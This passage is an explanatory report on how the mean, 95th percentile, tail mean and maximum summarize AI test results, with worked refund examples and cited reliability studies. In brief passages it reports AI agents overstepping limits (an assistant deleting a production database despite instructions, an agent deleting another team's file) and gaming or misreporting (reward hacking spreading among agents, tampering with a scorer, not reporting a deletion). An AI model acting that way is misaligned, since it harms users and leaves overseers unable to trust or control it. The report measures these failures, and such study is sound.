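# Tail-risk measures for AI reliability: what the mean, the 95th percentile and the maximum tell a deployer

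## Defects, distributions and the numbers that summarize them

A tail-risk measure is a number that describes the bad end of a range of outcomes, such as an investor's losses on the worst days of the year or a machine's errors on its worst jobs. The name comes from the graph of how often each size of outcome occurs, which ends in a long, thin tail when small outcomes are common and large ones are rare. Finance and structural engineering have used such measures for decades, and testers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar need. A test yields hundreds or thousands of results, but whoever decides whether to deploy the system usually sees only one or two numbers that summarize them, most often the mean, the 95th percentile, the average of the worst cases or the maximum. Because these numbers are defined differently, they can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

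### What a reliability claim contains

Reliability engineering studies whether products and systems keep working as their users require, and how to show that they do. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's ability to do what people require of it without failing, for a given time and in given conditions. The *reliability* entry in Electropedia, an online vocabulary for electrical engineers, also allows engineers to measure this period in operating cycles or distance run, as long as they state the unit. For AI systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests miles, task-hours or tool calls (each time the AI system uses another piece of software). The amount of use, in any of these units, is called exposure.

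According to the same paper, a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

Pan and colleagues define failure to include both wrong answers and unacceptable ways of working, such as a breach of privacy or an unauthorized action. For systems that generate text and plans, they add two rules. A correct answer that follows from an invalid chain of reasoning is a failure, and a system that declines to answer or passes the case to a person because its reasoning lacks support has performed reliably. Another team could reasonably reject either rule, and would then get a different failure rate from the same logs.

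Operating conditions are the inputs, users, tools and environment that the claim covers. Pan and colleagues call them the operational envelope, and include in it foreseeable hostile inputs and ways the system's context may drift. Evidence means tests before deployment, and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It stops being valid when the conditions change materially.

Their worked example applies these parts to self-driving cars. Companies that test the cars on California's public roads must report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Failure here is a disengagement, not a crash. The conditions are public-road testing in California from December 2017 to November 2019, and the evidence is the companies' reports of events and mileage. Four companies reported a total of 479 disengagements. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had only 58, but Waymo's cars drove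 so much further that Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles against 0.083. Raw counts, without the exposure, would rank the two companies in the wrong order. Even the rates don't support claims about crashes, because a car can behave dangerously without anybody taking over.

### Counting defects and measuring them

A defect is the measured size of a system's departure from the requirement on one case. Many departures vary in size, but some, such as disengagements, either happen or do not. To cover both kinds, the defect is set to 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure when testers record only pass or fail.

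Quality control uses "defect" more narrowly. The American Society for Quality's guide *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures* defines a defect as a departure severe enough to make a product unfit for normal or foreseeable use, so the definition already includes a threshold. In the broader sense, a defect can be trivially small, and the threshold is a separate choice. The failure rate is the share of cases whose defect exceeds a stated threshold, so it changes with the threshold even when the system's behavior stays the same.

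Manufacturing has long distinguished between counting and measuring. In ASQ's terms, inspection "by attributes" counts the items that have some characteristic. Inspection "by variables" measures each item, such as its length or a time, and so records how close it came to its limit.

AI testing has both. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. One of their two sets of tasks, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. A language model checked each task's record against four constraints: the agent had to avoid unauthorized changes, get transaction amounts right, verify the customer's identity and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. The compliance score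 is the share of tasks without any violation. This makes noncompliance a counted defect, since a task with three violations scores the same as a task with one.

Their harm score grades the violations instead. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1.0, and a task with several violations takes the weight of the worst. This measure is coarse, because the researchers chose the weights and nobody observed that a high-severity violation does four times the harm of a low-severity one. Other defects have natural units. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and a deployer could record the error in dollars. A late answer's delay can be measured in seconds, and the error in a car's estimate of its own position in metres.

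A deployer can turn a measured defect into a counted one by setting a limit and checking whether the defect exceeds it, but can't recover the measurements from the count unless someone kept them. If a log records only "wrong refund", for example, the deployer can't later calculate the average size of the error or its average over the worst cases.

The unit of assessment is what counts as one case. It can be a request, a repeated run of the same task, a user, a patient, a device or the training run that produced a model. Suppose 100 people send ten requests each and ten of the 1,000 requests go badly. The failure rate per request is 1%, but the share of users who met a failure is 1% if all ten bad requests came from one person and 10% if they came from ten people. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 airline tasks five times, which makes 26 cases if the unit is the task and 130 if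 it is the run. Every number defined below depends on this choice, and a figure for "the worst 5%" is ambiguous without a stated unit.

### From a distribution to a single number

The defect distribution shows how often defects of each size occur over a stated population of cases. The standard way to write it down is the cumulative distribution function, F. For any size x, F(x) is the share of cases whose defect is x or less. If a test has n cases with defects d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, then

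F(x) = (number of cases with dᵢ ≤ x) / n.

As x grows, F(x) rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing. Its complement, 1 − F(x), is the share of cases with a defect larger than x, usually called the survival function (see *Related Distributions* in NIST's statistics handbook). If L is the largest acceptable defect size, 1 − F(L) is the failure rate at the limit L.

F is the full record of how often defects of each size occurred in the test. Each of the following measures reduces it to one number.

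**The mean** is the sum of all the defects divided by the number of cases:

mean = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

When defects are either 0 or 1, their sum is the number of failures, so their mean is the failure rate.

**The 95th percentile**, or p95, is the smallest value that at least 95% of defects do not exceed:

p95 = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ 0.95.

Rockafellar (2015), in *Convexity and Reliability in Engineering Optimization*, gives this definition for any level p between 0 and 1 and calls the value a quantile. In a test of 1,000 cases, the p95 is the 950th defect when the defects are sorted from smallest to largest. The word "smallest" in the definition matters when F is flat at exactly 0.95. If 950 cases have a defect of 1 and the other 50 have a defect of 30, every value from 1 up to 30 has at least 95% of cases at or below it, so the p95 is 1. In finance, the same quantity is called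 value at risk.

Percentiles and failure rates both describe the same distribution of defects. A failure rate is the share of cases with a defect above a chosen size, and a percentile is the smallest size that at least a chosen share of cases do not exceed. The p95 is therefore at most 10 exactly when no more than 5% of cases have a defect above 10.

**The tail mean** is the average defect over the worst cases, here the worst 5% unless another share is given. It is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, both common in finance, and Rockafellar prefers "superquantile" for engineering. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) uses "tail mean" for the average of the lowest profits, and expected shortfall is that average with the sign reversed. Larger defects are worse, so the tail mean in this report averages the highest values.

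In a test of 1,000 cases, the average of the 50 largest defects, or the top 5%, estimates the tail mean. Acerbi and Tasche prove that, as a sample of independent cases grows, the average of its largest 5% converges to the tail mean of the whole population.

Ties need some care. When many cases share the p95 value exactly, "the cases at or beyond the p95" may make up far more than 5% of the total, and "the cases beyond the p95" may make up far less. Rockafellar deals with this by splitting the tied group and taking only as much of it as will bring the tail to exactly 5%. As a formula,

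tail mean = 20 × [ (sum of all defects larger than p95) / n + p95 × (F(p95) − 0.95) ].

The factor 20 is 1/0.05. The first term inside the bracket covers the cases clearly in the tail, and the second adds tied cases until the tail holds 5% of the total.

The tail can be defined as any share of the cases. If it includes every case, the tail mean equals the ordinary mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the tail mean rises towards the largest value the defect can take. At any given level, the tail mean is at least as large as both the percentile and the ordinary mean. The percentile itself can be above or below the mean, and even a p95 can be well below it.

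**The observed maximum** is the largest defect found in a given test. The worst case is the largest defect possible within the operating conditions, whether or not any test has found it. If a test is conducted within those conditions, the worst case is at least as bad as the observed maximum. The test alone cannot rule out a larger defect, and some kinds of defect may have no upper bound.

The same gap between test results and actual use affects the other measures, since a test normally covers only a sample of the cases that the system will meet. Statisticians therefore attach a confidence level to a bound, which is how often the procedure behind it would give a correct bound if the test were repeated many times. The confidence level is separate from the level of a percentile, although both are often set at 95%. A tolerance limit uses both kinds of level. It is a value that, at a stated confidence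 level, covers at least a stated share of all cases, as in "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of refunds are wrong by no more than $20". The example below treats the 1,000 tested cases as the whole population, so it does not address how many cases such a statement requires.

### Three systems with the same mean

Suppose a company is choosing between three customer-service agents, A, B and C, and tests each on 1,000 refunds. A refund's defect is the number of dollars by which it is wrong. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

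System A is wrong by $1 on 900 refunds and by $11 on the other 100. System B is wrong by $1 on 960 refunds and by $26 on the other 40. System C is wrong by $1 on 999 refunds and by $1,001 on the remaining one.

The total error is $2,000 for each system: 900 + 1,100 for A, 960 + 1,040 for B, and 999 + 1,001 for C. All three means are therefore $2, so a company that looked only at the mean would have no reason to prefer one agent to another.

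The p95 is the 950th entry in each list, sorted from smallest to largest. In A, the errors of $11 begin at the 901st entry, so the p95 is $11. In B, the errors of $26 begin at the 961st entry, and in C only the last entry is above $1, so both have a p95 of $1, which is below their mean.

The tail mean is the average error of the worst 50 refunds. In A, all 50 are wrong by $11, so the tail mean is $11. In B, the worst 50 are the 40 errors of $26 and ten of the $1 errors, which total $1,050 and average $21. In C, they are the single error of $1,001 and 49 errors of $1, which also total $1,050 and average $21. B and C match because each system's errors exceed a flat $1 per refund by $1,000 in total, and in both B and C all of that excess falls within the worst 50 refunds. In A, the excess is spread over 100 refunds, so only half of it falls within the worst 50.

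These results depend on how ties are treated. Acerbi and Tasche discuss another measure, the tail conditional expectation, which averages every case at or beyond the percentile. In B and C the p95 is $1 and every refund is wrong by at least $1, so this measure would average all 1,000 refunds and return $2, the ordinary mean. For A it would return $11. That would reverse the order of the systems and make A look the worst of the three, with the same data and the same 5%. A deployer who receives a figure labelled "CVaR" or "expected shortfall" has good reason to ask how the software computed it.

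An acceptance limit is the highest value a summary number can have for the system to go into use. Suppose one person at the company proposes a p95 of at most $10, another a tail mean of at most $15, and a third no observed error above $30. The table gives the measures for each system and, in the bottom rows, the outcome of each rule.

| | Errors in 1,000 refunds | Mean | p95 | Tail mean (worst 5%) | Observed maximum |
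|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 of $1, 100 of $11 | $2 | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| System B | 960 of $1, 40 of $26 | $2 | $1 | $21 | $26 |
| System C | 999 of $1, 1 of $1,001 | $2 | $1 | $21 | $1,001 |
| Acceptance limit | | none | $10 | $15 | $30 |
| Systems that pass | | | B and C | A only | A and B |

Under the p95 rule, the company rejects A and may deploy B or C. A fails because 10% of its refunds are wrong by more than $10, twice the share the rule allows. The share is 4% for B and 0.1% for C. The tail-mean rule gives the opposite result, and only A passes. Under the maximum rule, A and B pass, and C fails because of one refund in a thousand. Each system passes one or two of the three rules.

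Whether a system passes depends on the limits as well as the measures. If the p95 limit were raised from $10 to $11, every system would pass that rule, and the same is true of the tail mean rule if its limit were raised to $21. But adjusting the limits can't make the rules equivalent, because they rank the systems differently. A is the worst by p95 but the best by tail mean, where B and C are tied. By observed maximum, C is the worst by a factor of almost 40.

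The three colleagues all used the same 3,000 refunds, and their arithmetic is correct. They disagree about what the company should protect itself and its customers against: frequent errors above some size, a high average loss in the bad cases, or a single very large error. Choosing a summary number settles that question even if nobody has discussed it, so the company has to work out which number fits which decision.

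## The mean and the failure rate

For some decisions the mean is the right number. A company that issues a million refunds a year and pays for every mistake itself wants to know the yearly bill, and can estimate it from two figures:

expected total harm = exposure × mean defect.

With a mean error of $2 per refund, the expected bill is $2 million, whichever of the three agents in the example above is used. The formula works for any shape of defect distribution. It also works when failures come in clusters, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the cases influence one another.

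### When the mean is enough

The company has to accept four premises to conclude from this formula that it needs only the mean. The first is that harms add up, so that two $10 errors are as bad as one $20 error. The second is that someone can compensate for each harm, with money or with benefits elsewhere. The third is that the defect scale includes everything the company cares about. The fourth is that the conditions of use stay the same as in the test.

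Adding up defects misrepresents the harm when harm grows faster than the size of the defect. If a self-driving car misjudges its position by a centimetre a hundred times, the errors total a metre and nobody notices, but a single error of a metre can put the car on the pavement. The company can account for this by converting each defect into harm before averaging, so that the small errors count for almost nothing and the large one for a great deal. Somebody then has to decide how much worse the large error is, and a poor decision will make the mean misleading.

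Even when harms add up, the expected bill can differ greatly from the actual bill when the system handles few cases. Suppose a shop issues 1,000 refunds a year using system C from the three-system example, which makes a $1,001 error on a random one in a thousand refunds and a $1 error on each of the others. The shop has a 37% chance of no large error in a year and a 26% chance of two or more. Its bill is as likely to be $1,000 as the expected $2,000. Over a million refunds, the bill would usually be within about 3% of the expected figure.

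A company can compensate a customer for a wrong charge by paying the money back, but other failures are much harder to make up for. Rabanser and colleagues mention the coding platform Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The company can add up its gains and losses across all its customers, but correct work for a thousand others doesn't compensate the owner of that database.

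The same researchers' safety score shows how the choice of scale can mislead. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the product from 1. The product is the mean severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as 0. An agent that commits a low-severity violation (weight 0.25) on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity violation (weight 1.0) on 1% of tasks. The two are equally safe only if a high-severity violation is four times as bad as a low-severity one, as the researchers' weights assume. For an airline worried about leaked passport details, that ratio is probably far too low.

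The last premise, stable conditions, is the easiest to overlook because the test results don't show when it fails. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, to test whether reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

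If those two rates held steady, the overall rate would be 6.2% with one agent in ten having a cheating neighbour, and 23% with half of them having one. A company that tested its agents one at a time would not have measured either overall rate. Clustering also makes the total harm less predictable, because failures that occur together do not average out as the shop's independent errors did.

People often combine failure rates by multiplying them, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors, both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

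### Failure rates and severity

Because a failure rate is a mean of zeros and ones, every failure adds the same amount to it, however severe.

The security startup Gray Swan publishes a reward-hacking score in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and in early December 2026 it covered 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

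Differences this large are informative however severe the cheating is, and a company choosing between a model at 0.8% and one at 62.8% hardly needs a finer measure. It might need one to choose between models at 4% and 8%. Faisal describes a run in which an agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. That run counts as one cheat, as would a run in which an agent tampered with its own scorer and harmed nobody.

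User reports suggest that the severity of failures can vary widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about misbehaving agents, with 3,607 in its published set. An AI model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe (irreversible or critical) in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more inclined to post about dramatic incidents. The collection also doesn't record how much the agents were used, so these shares of complaints can't be converted into failure rates. Still, a plain count of failures would give each of the 121 severe cases the same weight as each of the 1,468 negligible ones.

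Averaging over scenarios also hides how failures are distributed among them. An agent that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, the same as an agent that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first agent would be useless to a customer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios, but other customers would have no trouble with it.

### The mean depends on what counts as a case

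Gray Swan gives each scenario equal weight, regardless of how often users face similar situations. Choosing a different unit of assessment produces a different mean from the same log.

Suppose 100 people use a system. Fifty of them send 19 requests each, and 2% of those requests fail. The other 50 send one request each, and 42% of those fail. The first group has 19 failures in 950 requests and the second has 21 in 50, so the failure rate per request is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The average of the users' individual failure rates is 22%. To estimate the total cost of failures, the company would multiply the 4% by the number of requests. The 22% is closer to what a typical customer experiences, and the company might want to know it if the 50 people who sent one request never came back.

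Once the company has a failure rate for each user, it can also take a percentile over users instead of a mean. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021 to test models on unfamiliar data, is an early example. In one of its tasks, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in its training data. The researchers calculated the accuracy for each reviewer and reported the 10th percentile. A standard model was right on about 72% of reviews on average, but only about 54% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. That reviewer's error rate, about 46%, was the 90th percentile of error rates across reviewers.

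Such a figure will mostly reflect luck unless it is based on many cases per user. If every user sent ten requests and each request had a 10% chance of failing, about a quarter of users would still see two or more failures.

The case can also be a whole training run. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on models that classify images or forecast time series, repeating each with 100 seeds. The distributions of results were often far from bell-shaped, especially in forecasting. Forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. Average performance was moderately correlated with robustness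 to the choice of seed in forecasting, but not at all in image classification.

Coakley and Gundersen note that most studies use three to ten seeds. With five seeds, a researcher has a 23% chance of seeing at least one run from the worst 5%. They also describe two systems that find names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better.

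This matters more to deployers that retrain their models. A company that retrains its forecasting model every month gets a new run each time and may eventually get a bad one, but a company that licenses one finished model can test that model and ignore the runs the developer discarded. The experiments don't cover large language models, which would be prohibitively expensive to train 100 times.

### Two agents with the same success rate

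Language-model agents vary from run to run even after training has ended. Two agents can each succeed on 90% of runs but fail in different ways. One always fails the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while the other fails a random tenth of its runs on every task. Both have a mean defect of 0.1, so the mean can't distinguish them, no matter how many runs are tested.

If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the fixed agent has a 0.90 chance of succeeding every time, which is the chance that the task is one it can do. The random agent's chance is 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

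Testers call this the all-of-k score and write it pass^k. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, and there are T tasks, then

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T.

With k = 1, this measure is the ordinary success rate. As k grows, it falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. For a given success rate a, it lies between aᵏ, when every task is equally risky, and a, when the agent either always or never succeeds on each task. The two agents here are these extreme cases. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a user who can try repeatedly and recognize a good answer.

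A tester doesn't know pₜ and has to estimate it from n runs with c successes. Raising c/n to the power k gives a result that is too high on average. The standard estimate is instead the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten pairs contain no failure, so the standard estimate is 0.6, while raising c/n to the power k gives 0.8² = 0.64. The standard estimate needs at least k runs of each task, so five runs are too few to estimate the value for k = 8.

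Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency. It is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on each task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success probability p. That variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

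The fixed agent therefore has an outcome consistency of 1. The random agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, but only if the tester runs each task many times. With few runs, chance makes the observed success rates more extreme than the true ones, so the score comes out too high. With five runs per task, as in the study, the random agent's expected score is 0.71, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

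| | Fixed agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At least one success in eight runs | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| All eight runs succeed (pass^8) | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency, many runs | 1 | 0.64 |
| Outcome consistency, expected with five runs | 1 | 0.71 |

The fixed agent looks better in the last three rows, and for many purposes it is, because its owner can find the tenth of tasks that it fails and send them elsewhere. But if the owner does nothing, the agent will fail the customers who need those tasks every time they try. With the random agent, a second attempt usually works, if somebody notices the first failure and it did no damage.

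### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure such differences in real agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the agents on τ-bench, the airline simulation, and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Results still varied between the five runs of each task, for reasons such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the tools' output, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

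From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers outcomes, the types of action an agent takes, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses. Robustness compares accuracy under tool faults, format changes and rewording with accuracy in normal conditions. Predictability covers calibration (whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time), discrimination (whether it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails), and the Brier score, which combines both. Safety consists of the compliance and harm scores.

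Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and by less than accuracy. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most models coped well with broken tools and altered formats, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, and severe violations were rare.

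Some apparent failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration both rose on the cleaned set, since an agent that confidently gave a right answer no longer appeared overconfident.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because they regard violations as a tail phenomenon, and give the example of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, a fall in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.96 would lower the overall score by only 0.01, and a rise of 0.04 in consistency would cancel it. They propose treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint instead, so that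 good results elsewhere can't offset violations. The safety score is itself a mean, though, so frequent mild violations can still give the same score as rare severe ones.

The researchers accept that measuring reliability separately would be unnecessary if agents were perfectly accurate, but they argue that current agents are far from that. At a 90% success rate, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, but at 99% the range is only 0.92 to 0.99, so separate consistency scores add little on tasks that agents almost always complete. The researchers also concede that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool.

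The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models tested are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the evidence doesn't show how consistent GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 is. An early preprint misstated the outcome-consistency calculation, which matters when comparing versions. Pan and colleagues have since extended the framework by adding recoverability and governability to the four groups, and they recommend all-of-k reporting.

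### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes the 50% time horizon, which is probably the best-known single figure for agents. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on each task six times, and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this is true of public models and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

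A time horizon is the task difficulty at which an agent reaches a chosen failure rate. Few deployers would accept a 50% failure rate in unsupervised work, so METR also calculates horizons at 80% success. When METR published its figures for GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Reducing the failure rate from one half to one fifth shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five.

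METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve through its two published points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate is not very reliable because it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. The assumption is therefore least reliable for the short tasks on which a 99% horizon would depend.

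A 50% horizon also doesn't show which kind of agent produced it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on those tasks was therefore at least 0.67, which puts it much nearer to the fixed agent than to the random one.

The horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's task set contained few tasks that long. The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time, the period over which the horizons of new models double, changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human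 times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A deployer usually needs the horizon of a particular model, which is less certain than the trend.

Conditions of use also matter, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while much office work has neither property. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, its reconstruction from benchmark results gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR, so the size of the gap is doubtful, but its direction is easier to believe. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that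 when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that led its capability index.

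## The 95th percentile

If the 95th percentile of an agent's refund errors is $10, up to one refund in twenty can be wrong by more than $10. Those errors could be $11 each or $11,000 each, and the 95th percentile would still be $10.

The number of errors above the 95th percentile (p95) depends on the number of cases. A company that issues a million refunds a year may make up to 50,000 such errors. If exactly 5% of cases exceed the p95 and the cases are independent, a customer who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of encountering at least one.

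For some defects, it doesn't matter how far a case exceeds the limit. If a caller hangs up after ten seconds of silence, the company loses that caller whether the answer would have taken 11 seconds or 60. The p95 of the response time describes that service well, provided the company can accept losing one caller in twenty. But a refund error of $11,000 is worse than one of $11, so the company also needs to know how large the errors above the p95 are, which the p95 doesn't show.

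### Why 95, and why not the maximum

The choice of the 95th percentile over the 90th or 99th is a convention. It comes partly from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Scientists often report the uncertainty of a measurement as a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

In *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, Pernot and Savin (2018) proposed judging methods for calculating molecular properties by the p95 of their absolute errors. They preferred 95 to 90 partly because specialists in the energy of chemical reactions already reported 95% ranges. When errors are symmetric around zero, the p95 of the absolute errors is half the width of such a range.

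Their other reasons were practical. Fewer cases lie beyond a higher percentile, so the estimate is less reliable. They found that a test with fewer than about 100 cases can hardly distinguish the 90th percentile from the 95th, and they advise against trusting a p95 from so few.

A maximum depends on a single case. In a test of 1,000 refunds, replacing one $5 error with a $1 million error changes the maximum to $1 million but moves the p95 at most to the next value in the sorted list. Pushing the p95 to $1 million would take 51 such replacements. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10, so that larger errors become steadily rarer. The true p95 is then about $30. Across many repeats of the test, the measured p95 would have a standard deviation of about $1.40, while the maximum would average about $75 with a standard deviation of about $13.

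The p95 is this steady only if the test contains errors of many sizes around the cut-off. System B in the three-system example makes a $26 error on 4% of refunds and a $1 error on the rest, so its true p95 is $1. In a test of only 100 refunds, it has a 21% chance of making six or more of the large errors, which would make the measured p95 $26.

### Why the mean and standard deviation are not enough

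Many published tests give only a mean and a standard deviation. Readers can work out the p95 from these if they know the shape of the distribution. When errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the p95 of their absolute size is 1.96 times the standard deviation, or 2.46 times the mean absolute error.

Without the shape, the two numbers only confine the p95 to a wide range. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability,

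mean − 0.23 × SD ≤ p95 ≤ mean + 4.36 × SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the defects. System A has a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $3, so its p95 could be anywhere between $1.31 and $15.08. It is in fact $11. An agent that was wrong by $1.39 on 96% of refunds and by $16.70 on the other 4% would have the same mean and the same standard deviation, but a p95 of $1.39.

Pernot and Savin looked for this problem in real data. They compared nine approximate methods for calculating the energy needed to break a molecule into its atoms against reference values for 222 molecules. Three of the methods had almost the same mean absolute error, about 0.9 kilocalories per mole for each atom, but their p95s were 2.5, 3.0 and 3.9. The method with the largest p95, CAM-B3LYP, also had the smallest median error of the three, 0.3, so it was the most accurate on a typical molecule.

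They also tried to estimate each p95 from the published averages, assuming normally distributed errors. The estimates were clearly too low for eight of the nine methods. But ranking the methods by p95 gave nearly the same order as ranking them by mean error, so in this dataset the p95 was more useful for knowing what errors to expect than for choosing a method.

*Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (Pernot, Huang and Savin, 2021) compares a machine-learning model trained on 1,000 molecules with MP2, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry, on 6,211 other molecules. The learned model ranked ahead of MP2 on mean absolute error (1.26 against 1.31 kcal/mol) but well behind it on the 95th percentile (4.7 against 3.35 kcal/mol). The learned model's worst error was almost 28 kcal/mol.

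The learned model was very accurate on most molecules and very inaccurate on a few. It came within 1 kcal/mol of the reference on 65% of molecules, compared with 46% for MP2. The cumulative error curves of the two methods cross at about 3 kcal/mol. The learned model would be better for a chemist who needs errors below 1 kcal/mol, and MP2 for one who mainly needs to avoid errors above 5 kcal/mol.

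Assuming normally distributed errors, 1.96 times the standard deviation gives a p95 of about 4.8 for the learned model, close to the true value. This is a coincidence, because the same assumption would put about a third of the model's errors beyond one standard deviation, and only 10% were.

Pernot and colleagues then identified 350 molecules with exceptionally large errors, many of them with several double bonds or rings, and moved them from the test set to the training set. After retraining, the model's p95 was 2.49, well below that of MP2. But most of the improvement came from making the test easier. Deleting the 350 molecules from the test set without retraining the model lowered the p95 to 2.71. When the researchers moved 350 random molecules instead, the p95 fell to 3.15 on a test set that still contained nearly all the difficult ones. A deployer who sees a p95 improve between two versions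 of a system should therefore check that both were tested on the same cases.

### Measuring the outline of a tumour

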